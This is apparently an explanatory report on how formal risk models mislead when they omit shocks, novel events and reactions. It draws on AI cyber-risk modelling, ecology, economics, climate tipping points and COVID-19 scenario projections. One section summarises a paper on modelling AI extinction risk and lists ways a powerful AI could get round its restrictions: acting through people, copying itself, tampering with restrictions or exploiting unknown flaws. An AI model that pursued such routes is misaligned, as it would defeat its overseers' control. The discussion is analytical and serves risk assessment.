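# Can formal risk models leave out unpredictable events without misleading?

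## What formal risk models leave out, and how that can mislead

A formal risk model is a set of equations, rules or probabilities from which analysts calculate the chance, size or timing of a harm or a change. Nuclear engineers use such models to estimate how often a reactor core will melt, and economists use them to predict how much money a tax will raise. AI researchers have more recently begun using them, for instance to estimate how much damage criminals could do with the help of a language model. Regulators have also begun to ask for them. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define what those methods are.

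Every formal risk model omits something. Few include wars, sudden bans, public revolts or inventions that nobody has thought of yet, and any of these could invalidate a careful calculation. How much an omission matters depends on what kind of factor is missing and what the model is used to claim. For example, the same omission can make the headline probability useless without changing how the model ranks two safety measures.

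### A small example, and why its builders stop where they do

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack into four quantities: the number of groups that try this type of attack, the number of attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year.

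In a simplified example with made-up numbers, 20 groups each make five attempts a year to attack a bank, so the bank faces 100 attempts a year. To succeed, an attacker must break in (a 50% chance), spread through the network (40%) and lock up the data before anyone notices (10%). The chance of doing all three is 2%, which means an average of two successful attacks a year. At $3 million each, the expected loss is $6 million a year. If a new AI system raises the chance of the last step from 10% to 20%, the expected loss doubles. Murray and colleagues use a more careful version of this method. They ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI system could solve test problems of a given difficulty, collect ranges as well as single numbers, and run the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges.

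Murray and colleagues drew 560 possible combinations from standard lists of attackers, targets and methods, and kept only a small set, mostly ones that were plausible and had historical precedent. They also set to zero the "leak" term, which is the chance that harm arrives by a route the model doesn't include. They concede that their selection leans towards historically common scenarios, but argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems fair for one year, but the argument gets weaker as the period gets longer.

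The most obvious reason to leave unpredictable events out is lack of data. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that even experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no earlier incidents or test results to calibrate on. Models also become harder to solve as they include more dependencies. Five quantities have ten pairs that might depend on each other and ten quantities have forty-five, so most current models assume independence. Bayesian networks, a common format that links events by conditional probabilities, cannot directly represent loops. Unless builders extend the method, they cannot model how defenders respond to attackers and attackers respond in turn. A builder who did include a term for war would have no way to check it. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models address have not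 happened.

### Shocks, novelty and reactions

A shock is an abrupt event of a known kind whose timing nobody can predict. Anyone modelling the bank's losses could list "war with a state that employs hackers" or "the government orders the AI system offline" and debate how likely each is. Economists often use the word for something milder. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models AI and labour markets in developing economies, includes four "exogenous shocks", each a series of random disturbances from a normal distribution (a bell curve). A model can include any number of these disturbances without representing an event such as a war.

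Novelty is an event, invention or behaviour of a kind the modeller had not listed and so gave no probability. It is hard to illustrate because any example, once written down, is only a scenario that nobody has modelled yet. Murray and colleagues mention one such scenario, in which an AI agent attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven computer worm. Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures*, argue that models represent what is known at the expense of what is unknown, and that surprises come from the unknown. Their examples are the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the coronavirus pandemic. But they also hold that neither should have surprised governments, which makes both events shocks rather than novelty in the sense used here, because people knew that banking crises and pandemics happen.

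A reaction is a change in people's behaviour caused by the modelled process or by the forecast itself. The bank reads that it should expect to lose $6 million, buys better backups and loses $1 million. The estimate now looks wrong, even though it prompted the bank to reduce its loss. Derbyshire and colleagues call this the "counter-performative" role of models. They connect it with the economist Robert Lucas's criticism in the 1970s that a policy chosen with a model's help can disrupt the regularities on which the model rests. Unlike shocks, reactions are partly systematic, so a modeller who understood the bank's management well enough could, in principle, include them.

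### What a model can claim

People put models to quite different uses, and a missing factor does not hurt all of them equally. With the bank's model, an analyst might make any of these claims:

- An unconditional forecast: how likely something is, everything considered. "There is a one-in-three chance that attacks cost the bank more than $6 million next year."
- A conditional projection: what would happen if listed assumptions held, with no claim that they will. "If the number of groups stays at twenty and nobody improves the defences, the chance is one in three."
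- A threshold claim: a process behaves differently above and below a certain value, whatever the date at which it reaches that value. "If the ransom from one success pays for enough attempts to produce more than one further success, attacks multiply. Otherwise they die out."
- A ranking of options: "Backups reduce the losses more than staff training does."
- An upper or lower bound: "Losses will come to at least $2 million."

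An unconditional forecast needs the strongest assumptions because it has to account for everything, including wars and inventions. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) states that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. A conditional projection states its assumptions so that readers can judge them. A threshold claim can still hold if a war changes only when the threshold is reached, but it fails if the war changes how the process works.

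Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that many current AI risk models may be lower bounds, since they cover only a fraction of the ways in which harm could come about. That holds if the models omit only further routes to harm, because each of those can only add to the total. But if a model also omits bans or better defences, which reduce the risk, the true risk could be above or below its estimate.

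### The arithmetic of an omitted shock

For a shock, elementary probability gives the size of the mistake. Let H be the harm and s the chance that the shock occurs within the period. Then

P(H) = (1 − s) × P(H without shock) + s × P(H with shock)

A model that omits the shock yields only P(H without shock). The omission error is the difference between the model's answer and the answer it would give if the builders had included the missing factor. Subtracting P(H without shock) from both sides gives its size, with a plus sign where the model's answer is too low:

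P(H) − P(H without shock) = s × [P(H with shock) − P(H without shock)]

Both probabilities in the bracket lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket lies between −1 and +1, and the error is at most s in either direction. If the shock has a 5% chance, leaving it out changes the answer by at most five percentage points, however severe its effects.

Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that criminals will use a certain AI system to shut down a hospital network within three years. It leaves out a 30% chance that the government abruptly orders the system offline. If that happened, the chance of a hospital network shutdown would be 20%, since criminals have other tools. Including the order gives 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 41%, so omitting it makes the estimate nine points too high. Now suppose the chance of a hospital network shutdown after the order is unknown, because criminals might give up or might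 move to an AI system with no safeguards. Setting that chance to 0% and then to 100% gives overall probabilities of 35% and 65%. The true value lies within this 30-point range, whose width equals s, the probability of the omitted order.

Econometricians call this kind of result partial identification. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) recommends it as the honest way to report what weak assumptions can support, but notes that many scientists still prefer a single number. When he first presented the approach in 1988, his colleague Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point."

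The cap on the error is useful, but it is easy to rely on too heavily. It grows with the horizon, since a shock with a 5% chance each year, independent from year to year, has about a 40% chance of striking at least once in ten years. It also applies to probabilities, not amounts. If the bank faces a 1% chance of an event that would cost it $10 billion, including that event raises the expected loss from $6 million to about $106 million. The formula also assumes that the model's answer is the one that holds if no shock occurs. A model estimated from decades of records may already include some past shocks in its averages, so adding them again would count them twice. Those averages are reassuring only if future shocks resemble past ones. Hendry and Pretis (2016), in *All Change! The Implications of Non-stationarity for Empirical Modelling, Forecasting and Policy*, trace a fundamental problem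 in economic forecasting to models that treat the record as timeless in this way.

A small absolute error can also be many times larger than the estimate itself. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to the chance that a risk report contains a hidden flaw. Suppose the report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had put the risk at 10%, the same chance of a flaw would barely change the overall probability.

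### Why novelty and reactions escape the formula

The formula still holds for novel events, but nobody can estimate the chance of a kind of event that nobody has listed. If s could be anything from 0 to 1, the answer could be anything from 0 to 100%. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, treats known and unknown omissions differently in its guidance on reactor risk studies. When analysts know that something is missing, they may use a pessimistic case to show that it would not matter much. For contributors to risk that nobody knows about, the guidance relies on other means, such as safety margins in the decision itself.

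A partial solution is to borrow a number from elsewhere. Ord and colleagues use the rate at which journals retract papers as a rough floor for the chance that a scientific argument contains a serious flaw. One statistical study put that rate at between 0.1% and 1% under close scrutiny. This is an outside adjustment, a correction that someone makes by judgement to a model's output for factors the model leaves out. It is probably better than implicitly treating the chance as zero. But it assumes that the next argument resembles the retracted ones, and a count of past failures gives little idea of how bad a new kind of failure would be.

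Reactions cause a different problem, because they change the probabilities after a forecast is published. If hospitals respond to a 50% warning by improving their defences, the chance is no longer 50%. In a simple case, one can solve for a forecast that stays correct after publication. For example, if publishing a probability p changes the real chance to 0.8 − 0.6p, only p = 0.5 stays correct. Hardly anyone knows the response that precisely, and a static model leaves it out entirely.

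### How the omission misleads

Leaving something out of a model can most obviously mislead by shifting the central estimate, so that a 41% chance appears as 50%. A nine-point error may not matter, but it would lead a hospital group that buys insurance whenever the chance exceeds 45% to buy insurance it otherwise wouldn't.

The stated range can also be too narrow, which is harder to spot because giving a range seems cautious. If the hospital model gives a range of 45% to 55% but leaves out the order to shut the system down, the range that allows for any effect of the order is 31.5% to 68.5%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own ranges, which express the experts' uncertainty about average values and so probably understate the total uncertainty where rare, extreme losses dominate. Derbyshire and colleagues raise the same worry about climate science, where an effort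 to narrow the estimated range of warming may have made its upper end look more certain than it is.

Rankings hold up better, since an omission that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. Jackson and colleagues treat it as a good sign when models disagree about total damage but agree about which measure works best. But an omission that affects the options unequally can reverse their order. Suppose a model finds that screening an AI system's users cuts the chance of a hospital shutdown to 20%, while repairing the hospitals' software cuts it only to 25%. Then add a 30% chance that somebody steals the AI system and posts it online, in which case the chance of a shutdown is 60% with screening and 30% with repairs. The overall chance becomes 32% with screening and 26.5% with repairs, so repairs are now better. If several models all left out the theft, their agreement wouldn't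 reveal the mistake.

Finally, readers can mistake a conditional result for a forecast. If a model assumes that investment will keep growing in order to estimate when AI systems will automate AI research, its estimate is not evidence that investment will keep growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress in accounts of how humans might gradually lose control to AI, and people can easily leave out that assumption when they repeat the conclusion.

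Manski's main example comes from the United States Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws. In March 2010 it estimated that the health care legislation then before Congress would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Its letter to Congress gave no range, and newspapers largely reported the figure as fact. For the following decade, the office offered only a broad range, and it declined to make year-by-year projections because insurance coverage, medical technology and doctors' habits might all change. Manski observes that changes in coverage and in doctors' habits could have begun soon after the law passed, within the ten years for which the office had given a single number.

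## The dispute over realism and tractability

Some critics think formal modellers should be as reluctant to give precise figures as the Congressional Budget Office was for the health care law's second decade, because what they leave out may well decide the outcome. Defenders reply that nobody can solve a model that contains everything, and that a model simple enough to solve can still be informative. Ecologists, economists and philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1950s, long before AI risk modelling began. Some of their objections apply to far more models than others do.

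### Models built from what people already know

Derbyshire and colleagues edit the journal *Futures* and wrote their guidance for people who want to publish models there. They argue that many statistical models of the future depend on two assumptions that human societies rarely satisfy, which is a more basic objection than that the models leave out variables.

One simplifying assumption is stationarity, which means that a series of measurements keeps the same average, spread and link between each value and earlier ones. If a 200-year record is stationary, estimates of those properties from two different 50-year stretches will roughly match. If it isn't, the forecast depends on which 50 years the modeller used. For example, a bank that estimated its losses to crime from the armed robberies of the 1970s would have learned very little about its losses to ransomware.

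The other assumption, ergodicity, means that a system will visit every state open to it if it runs for long enough. Real systems often depend on their path, because past events permanently close off some states. Suppose that 1% of banks fail each year. If banks were ergodic, each one would fail and recover repeatedly, and might spend about 1% of its time in failure. But a failed bank usually stays failed, and at 1% a year a given bank has about a 63% chance of failing within a century. An analyst who used the industry's yearly average to describe one bank's long-run prospects would badly understate the danger.

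Derbyshire and colleagues think both assumptions fail mainly because people reflect on their situation and change what they do. Agent-based models, which simulate individual people or firms, don't need the same statistical assumptions. But the modeller still has to program the rules that the simulated people follow, so these models also have trouble with behaviour that changes in new ways. The editors ask authors to consider six principles:

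- Transparency: non-experts can understand the paper, and the authors disclose hidden assumptions such as stationarity and say when the model might mislead.
- Reflexivity: the authors consider what their model draws attention away from, and how its use might change behaviour.
- Inclusivity: the authors ask which groups of people the model's categories and averages hide.
- Complexity, but not complicatedness: the model allows for patterns that arise only from the interaction of its parts, without piling up parameters.
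- Relevance over precision: a broad picture of possible futures matters more than an exact figure.
- Contribution: the authors explain what the model offers besides predictions.

The fourth principle shows that the editors do not want modellers to put everything back in. They cite Google Flu Trends, which tracked influenza from people's searches. Google launched it in about 2007 and withdrew it in about 2015. It used many parameters and picked up accidental correlations between searches and flu, and a model with just two parameters later did better. Adding detail can make a model fit past data better but make it worse at predicting anything new. The editors would like to publish more modelling, provided that authors stop presenting the results as objective knowledge of the future. They therefore disagree with the defenders of simple models less than the tone of the debate suggests.

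### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Karl Popper argued more radically in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, at least as far as it depends on new knowledge. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it.

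The argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, the hardest part of what the previous section called novelty, but it applies less to their pace. A drug company can't list the molecules its chemists will find ten years from now, but it can make a reasonable estimate of how many new drugs regulators will approve, because approvals have a long record. Such an estimate relies on stationarity, so a discovery that transformed drug research would invalidate it.

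Popper himself thought that economists and others could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. In this report's terms, his argument counts against unconditional forecasts over periods long enough for discoveries to matter, but not against conditional projections. For example, a forecaster can project what will happen "if no cheaper method of attack appears" without claiming to know whether one will.

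### Small errors in a model's equations

A model whose equations are slightly wrong can mislead even when its conditions are stated. In many nonlinear systems, including the weather, a tiny difference in the starting point produces a large difference later. Forecasters deal with this by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argue that this remedy works only if the model is perfect. If the equations differ even slightly from how the real system behaves, which they call structural model error, the resulting probabilities may be useless for decisions.

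An invented example shows how this can happen. A dial has 1,000 marks, and its pointer starts somewhere between 100 and 100.4. In the model, the reading doubles every minute, continuing from zero whenever it passes 1,000. After eight minutes, every possible starting point leads to a reading between 600 and 702.4, so the modeller is certain that the pointer is in that range. But the real dial doubles the reading and then adds one mark each minute. The extra marks double too, and after eight minutes they add up to 255. The pointer is therefore between 855 and 957.4, a range to which the model gave zero probability. Running the model from a million more starting points within the same initial range would not have helped, because every run would have used the same wrong rule.

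Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, describe model imperfection as a "poison pill". If that meant that nobody should trust any imperfect nonlinear model, the conclusion would be too broad, because it would rule out the basic finding that human activity is warming the climate and will continue to do so. Weather forecasters also use imperfect models, but they can check whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance.

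The dial example suggests why some claims hold even when a model leaves something out. From almost any starting point, the pointer spends about a tenth of its time in each tenth of the dial, with or without the extra mark. A modeller who left out the mark would get the long-run frequencies right, but the position after eight minutes completely wrong. So the argument by Frigg and colleagues gives a reason to check whether errors grow in a particular model, and how quickly, but it doesn't establish that they always grow.

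### Levins and the cost of realism

The best-known defence of leaving things out of a model comes from ecology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, began by imagining a model that included everything. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. No computer of the time could solve the equations. Even if one could, the solution would be so complicated that it would mean nothing to biologists.

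Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Many fishery biologists give up generality. They model the short-term behaviour of one species and measure it carefully to get precise predictions. Physicists who move into biology tend to give up realism, writing exact equations for idealised predators and prey much as they would for a frictionless surface. Levins preferred to give up precision. His models specify only that one quantity rises with another, or that one is larger than another, and their conclusions take the same form.

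Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the question. The founders of population genetics assumed a constant environment, though they knew that environments change. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect lies between the effects of those two constant values, so including the variation would have complicated the model without changing the answer. The assumption became useless when later biologists asked how species adapt to changing environments.

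This is a good defence of leaving out factors whose effects have known limits, but a weaker defence of leaving out shocks. Levins more or less conceded this when he wrote that general models omit factors that have "large effects but only in rare cases".

In 1993 the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist Steven Orzack objected that the trade-off isn't inevitable. The equation dN/dt = rN describes a population N that grows at a constant rate r. Adding a term for crowding gives dN/dt = rN + aN², which includes the first equation as the special case where a = 0. The new equation therefore covers more situations, and it is more realistic wherever crowding matters.

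Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that he had never denied that a modeller could improve all three qualities together. A poor model can improve a lot in all three, but as it gets better, further gains in one quality reduce another. He added that an extra term takes work even if its value turns out to be zero, because somebody has to look for the effect and measure it. He also asked why anyone would stop adding terms if extra terms always improved everything.

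He also argues in his reply that adding detail can make a model less realistic, a point that seems especially relevant to risk models. The statement that plants need nutrients is general but true. If a modeller replaces "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium, the model is more detailed but less realistic, because it now implies that nitrogen and phosphorus don't matter. Similarly, an analyst who adds a war and a ban to a risk model may lead readers to assume that the list of shocks is complete.

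### What agreement between models is worth

Levins also proposed a way to find out which conclusions depend on the simplifications. Biologists would study the same problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that a result on which the models agree probably comes from the shared assumption.

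One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. He reached it with a model that has two distinct habitats, another that has a continuous range of environments, and a third that follows the genetics explicitly. He contrasted this with the claim that fast-reproducing species have smaller average populations. Two standard models supported that claim, but adding a single term for deaths from outside predators could reverse it.

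Suppose a population x grows according to dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where K is the number the habitat can support, and predators remove a fraction p of the population each year. The population settles where growth balances the losses, at x = K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, a species with r = 0.2 settles at 500, and one with r = 0.5 settles at 800. The faster breeder now has the larger population. Omitting the predators would have got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong.

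Orzack and Sober did not accept that agreement between models counts as evidence. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true. But their agreement proves nothing if all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true. According to Bycroft's *Going Outside the Model* (2010), Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

Levins replied that his critics had the logic wrong. The models share a part that may be true, and each adds a simplification for convenience. Call the shared part C, the simplifications V1, V2 and V3, and the result R. If C and V1 together imply R, and so do C and V2, and C and V3, then C implies R whenever at least one of the simplifications holds. If the simplifications cover every admissible alternative, one of them must hold, so C alone implies R. If they cover most of the plausible alternatives, R becomes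 more credible. Researchers still need observations to choose C and to test what follows from it.

Harris notes that philosophers remain divided about this. The reply seems right within its limits, but it is weak here because it requires the simplifications to cover the plausible alternatives. If ten models of cybercrime treated hackers' skill in ten different ways but all assumed peace between the major powers, even close agreement among them would provide no evidence about a war.

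### Uses other than prediction

Much of the criticism assumes that people build models to predict. In *Why Model?* (2008), Joshua Epstein, who builds simulations of epidemics and societies, listed sixteen other reasons. One is to explain. Plate tectonics explains why earthquakes happen, he noted, although geologists cannot use it to predict the date of the next one. People can also use models to guide data collection, find analogies, raise new questions, identify the most important uncertainties, put plausible limits on outcomes, reveal trade-offs and find options during a crisis. Other uses are showing that a popular belief conflicts with the data, training practitioners and making policy debates more disciplined.

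Epstein also argued that people cannot avoid models. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic would spread is already using a mental model, whose assumptions nobody else can inspect. This is a strong answer to critics who would replace formal models with informal judgement, since informal judgement also leaves things out.

But even when a model isn't used for prediction, only some omissions are harmless. Plate tectonics still explains earthquakes if a government falls, and a training exercise can be valuable even if its scenario never happens. A claim about the plausible limits of an outcome is less secure, because a missing factor can push the outcome beyond those limits. A claim about a trade-off between two policies has the same weakness as a ranking.

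### When the average shifts

Economists have had more practice than most modellers at being wrong because of events outside their equations. Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish three kinds of unpredictability, which Hendry and a co-author illustrate with dice in an article for the Oxford Martin School:

- Intrinsic unpredictability is random variation that no available information can reduce, though the odds are known. Three sixes in a row come up on average once in 216 attempts with a fair die.
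- Instance unpredictability comes from rare, extreme outcomes under odds that stay the same. Ten sixes in a row are a one-in-60-million event, and nobody can tell in advance when they will come up.
- Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the odds themselves change at an unexpected time. A cheat switches a hidden magnet on or off, and the other players go on calculating with the old odds.

An extreme outcome under constant odds can look identical at first to a change in the odds, but the results that follow differ. For any distribution with finite variance, the chance of a result at least ten standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100, and the chance of two in a row, if they are independent, is at most 1 in 10,000. After a change in the average, however, apparently extreme results keep occurring because they are typical of the new average.

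Hendry and Mizon think shifts in the average are usually the most damaging kind of shift. A forecaster who lacks some ordinary piece of information makes less accurate forecasts, but they are still right on average as long as the odds don't change before the forecasts come due. If the average moves in that time, the forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction.

Suppose a firm sells 100 machines a month, give or take about 5, until a foreign government bans some of them and average sales drop to 80. A model with a fixed average of 100 now overestimates sales by about 20 a month on average, and its typical error rises from 5 to nearly 21. A forecaster who simply repeats last month's figure makes the same mistake in the first month of the ban. After that, the forecasts are right on average, with a typical error of about 7. This method also has a typical error of about 7 when sales are stable,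 so the fixed average does better in those periods.

In March 2009 Hendry tried this approach while teaching a course at Japan's central bank. He and his audience learned that the country's exports were down 40% on the year before, which the bank's forecasts had completely missed. Asked what his methods would predict for the following month, Hendry suggested another 40% fall, while his audience expected a return towards normal. According to the Oxford Martin School article, exports eventually fell 70% year on year before recovering. Conventional forecasts were too high as exports fell and too low as they recovered. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* proposes combining a model of causes with a device that adapts quickly in this way, so that forecasters don't have to choose between them.

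Correcting a model after a shock it omitted seems sensible if the forecaster can forecast again, as with export figures, which arrive every month. People who model an irreversible catastrophe can't rely on correcting the model afterwards, so they would have to get the essential causes right beforehand.

### What a model of extinction would have to include

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers the hypothesis that an AI system pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction. It examines what a model must contain before it can help assess a particular argument for that hypothesis. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether such a powerful system is possible.

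They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Bob believes that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved before it arrives. A crude model could test Bob's argument, but only if the Moon can move in it. A model with a stationary Moon would be uninformative, however accurately it described the engine. More generally, a useful way to judge an omission is by whether the argument relies on the missing factor, rather than by how much of the world the model leaves out.

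The argument about AI runs roughly as follows. People cannot specify their values perfectly, an AI with a faulty goal has reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, humans depend on those surroundings, and a powerful enough AI can get round any restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues derive these conditions for a model that could test it:

- The builders must have tried to represent reality at least roughly.
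- Concepts such as happiness or harm cannot be basic building blocks. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" has already assumed away the difficulty of defining them.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost any part of its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one route round its restrictions. It might act through people or organisations that respond flexibly, make copies of itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of the environment, or exploit something that its designers didn't know about.

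The last of those routes is an attempt to build novelty into a model. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that a model could include novelty if some of the environment's rules were kept secret from the AI's designer. Those rules could then surprise the designer, though not the person who wrote them.

For a rigorous analysis, they also require that an outstanding team of experts be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for the AI and prove that it is nearly optimal. Mathematicians can do this for some forms of poker, but nobody can do it for the real world. Each of the other conditions tends to make the task harder, so a model that met them all might be too complex to analyse, and then theory could neither confirm nor rule out the danger. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about.

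The paper doesn't prove that no such model exists, but it gives reasons to expect that one would be complex. Its conditions are necessary rather than sufficient, so a model could meet all of them and still be inadequate. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest that an environment nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments, and that researchers may be able to split the problem into smaller questions that simpler models can answer. A model that doesn't represent extinction might, for example, still be informative about whether an AI can get round one type of restriction, but its builders couldn't present the result as a probability of extinction.

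### Which claims the objections reach

Popper's argument applies to unconditional forecasts whose outcome depends on future discoveries. Stationarity matters more widely, because a conditional projection also fails if it relies on a relationship estimated from old data and that relationship changes. Its author can honestly list "the relationship stays the same" as an assumption, but the projection becomes less useful as that assumption becomes less plausible.

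Structural model error affects conditional projections as well as unconditional forecasts, because nobody can list an unnoticed error among a projection's conditions. How much the error matters depends on the model's mathematics. In the bank example from the previous section, the expected loss is a product of a few quantities, so an estimate of one quantity that is 1% too high makes the loss 1% too high, and the error does not grow over time. A model that feeds its outputs back into its inputs can compound errors, so it needs much closer checking, even if its author never gives dates for its results.

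The complaint that models direct attention to what their builders already know is the only one that applies to every model, including those that only rank options or locate a threshold. Omitting the predators, for example, reversed a conclusion that contained no forecast. But scenarios, stories and expert opinions have the same weakness, so it is a reason to look for important omissions rather than to give up modelling. When someone can describe the missing factor, they can also test its effect directly by adding it to the model and seeing what changes.

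### Putting tipping points back into climate models

Simon Dietz and colleagues ran such a test in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021). A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system undergoes a large change that is often hard to reverse. Most economic models of climate damage had left tipping points out or represented them very crudely. The team used published studies to build simplified versions of eight tipping points, including thawing permafrost and the disintegration of ice sheets. They added these to a single model and compared its results with and without them.

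They measured the difference in the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Including the tipping points raised this cost by about 25% in their main calculation. The spread of estimates was wide and lopsided, with roughly a 10% chance that the tipping points would more than double the cost.

Whether a 25% error matters depends on the decision. If the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne without tipping points, including them raises it to $62.50. A measure that prevents emissions for $40 a tonne is worthwhile either way, but one that costs $60 is worthwhile only if the analyst includes tipping points. How the two measures rank doesn't change, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever measure prevents it. The 10% chance of a doubling may matter more than the average to a government that mainly wants to avoid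 very bad outcomes.

The test is only as reliable as the model of the factor being added back. In 2022 Steve Keen and colleagues objected that the estimated damages were far too small to fit what climate scientists expect from such changes. Dietz and colleagues replied that their results were informative, though probably a lower bound. The team could add these eight tipping points only because scientists had already identified and studied them, so the 25% excludes any still undiscovered.

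## Pandemic projections that assumed no new variant

Dietz and colleagues had no quick way to check the figure they got by adding tipping points to a climate model, but epidemic modellers learned within months how accurate their projections were. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American research teams published projections of infections and deaths that depended on stated assumptions. One early assumption was that no new variant of the virus would become dominant, but this happened three times in 2021. The projections and the later counts are both public, so researchers can measure how long the assumption held and how accurate the projections were until it failed.

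### Four scenarios and several models

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub began work in December 2020, bringing together university teams and government agencies. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), many of whom had contributed to the Hub, provide the main evidence on its accuracy in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. All the Hub's results were conditional projections.

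In nearly every round, the organisers and public health officials chose two uncertain factors and set two levels for each, which gave four scenarios. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a variant that spreads quickly or slowly. Between four and nine teams then ran their own models on all four scenarios to estimate weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the states and the whole country over 12 to 52 weeks. The Hub completed 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022 and published 14 of them, with nearly 1.8 million projections in all.

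The organisers combined the teams' results by averaging probabilities. Suppose one model puts next month's hospital admissions between 10,000 and 20,000 a week, and another puts them between 40,000 and 50,000. Averaging the probabilities gives each range a 50% chance. Averaging the ends of the ranges instead would give 25,000 to 35,000, which both models had ruled out. The Hub preferred averaging probabilities because it treats the models as rival hypotheses and preserves their disagreement. From the fourth round on, the Hub also discarded the most extreme values before averaging.

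### Why the next variant was missing

In the first rounds, health officials mostly wanted to know about vaccine supply and measures such as distancing. The Hub included variants that scientists had already identified, and from the second round some scenarios varied how easily a known variant spread. It left out the next variant because nobody could know when it would arrive or what it would be like. Adding it would also have meant dropping another factor or doing much more work, because every team has to run its model on every scenario. Two factors with two levels each make four scenarios, while five factors make 32.

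In September 2021, two of the Hub's four scenarios included an imaginary variant more infectious than Delta, which was then dominant. Omicron arrived that winter. Like the imaginary variant, it was a new strain, but it also evaded much of the immunity people had built up, and Howerton and colleagues count it as unanticipated. The Hub cancelled another round that was almost ready. A modeller can therefore include the right kind of shock but describe it too narrowly to be useful.

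Later rounds included hypothetical new variants. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub (2022) describes one that partly evades immunity and starts circulating on 1 May, and another that emerges in the autumn, in its notes on that year's rounds. It warns that a real variant might be very different. By the sixteenth round, the Hub used broad categories of variants with similar levels of immune escape instead of specifying individual ones. According to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a round released in June 2023 used six scenarios, with different rates of immune escape, to look two years ahead.

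### How long the assumption lasted

Howerton and colleagues considered a round's scenarios invalid once an unanticipated variant made up more than half of US infections. Alpha passed that threshold on 3 April 2021, Delta on 26 June and Omicron on 25 December. Changes in the dominant variant caused major departures from the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds. The scenarios stayed close to reality for a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16. They were about five weeks old when the Hub published the projections, because the teams needed time to run their models.

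The average probably overstates how long rounds stayed valid in 2021. For five of the rounds that a new variant invalidated, Howerton and colleagues list the number of weeks that counted as valid: 13, 22, 16, 13 and 13. None exceeds 22, so longer-lasting rounds must have raised the average. The last four rounds lasted longer, since they allowed for new variants and the evaluation treats them as valid throughout. But they counted as valid partly because no data existed to check their assumptions about immune escape.

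Three variants account for all the takeovers, which is a small sample however many projections they affected, but it allows a rough calculation. If takeovers happen at random at a rate of three a year, the chance of avoiding one is about 79% over four weeks, 50% over 12 weeks and 22% over 26 weeks. In the formula for an omitted shock, s would be 0.78 for a six-month projection, so the cap on the omission error gives hardly any protection. Epidemiologists were starting to have a record from which to estimate s by mid-2021, while people who make AI forecasts conditional on no slowdown have no comparable record.

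### Accuracy before and after a takeover

A projection can miss because its assumptions turned out false or because the model was poor. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues first dropped the weeks after an unanticipated variant took over. For the remaining weeks, they kept only the scenarios whose assumptions about vaccination and variants came closest to what happened. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

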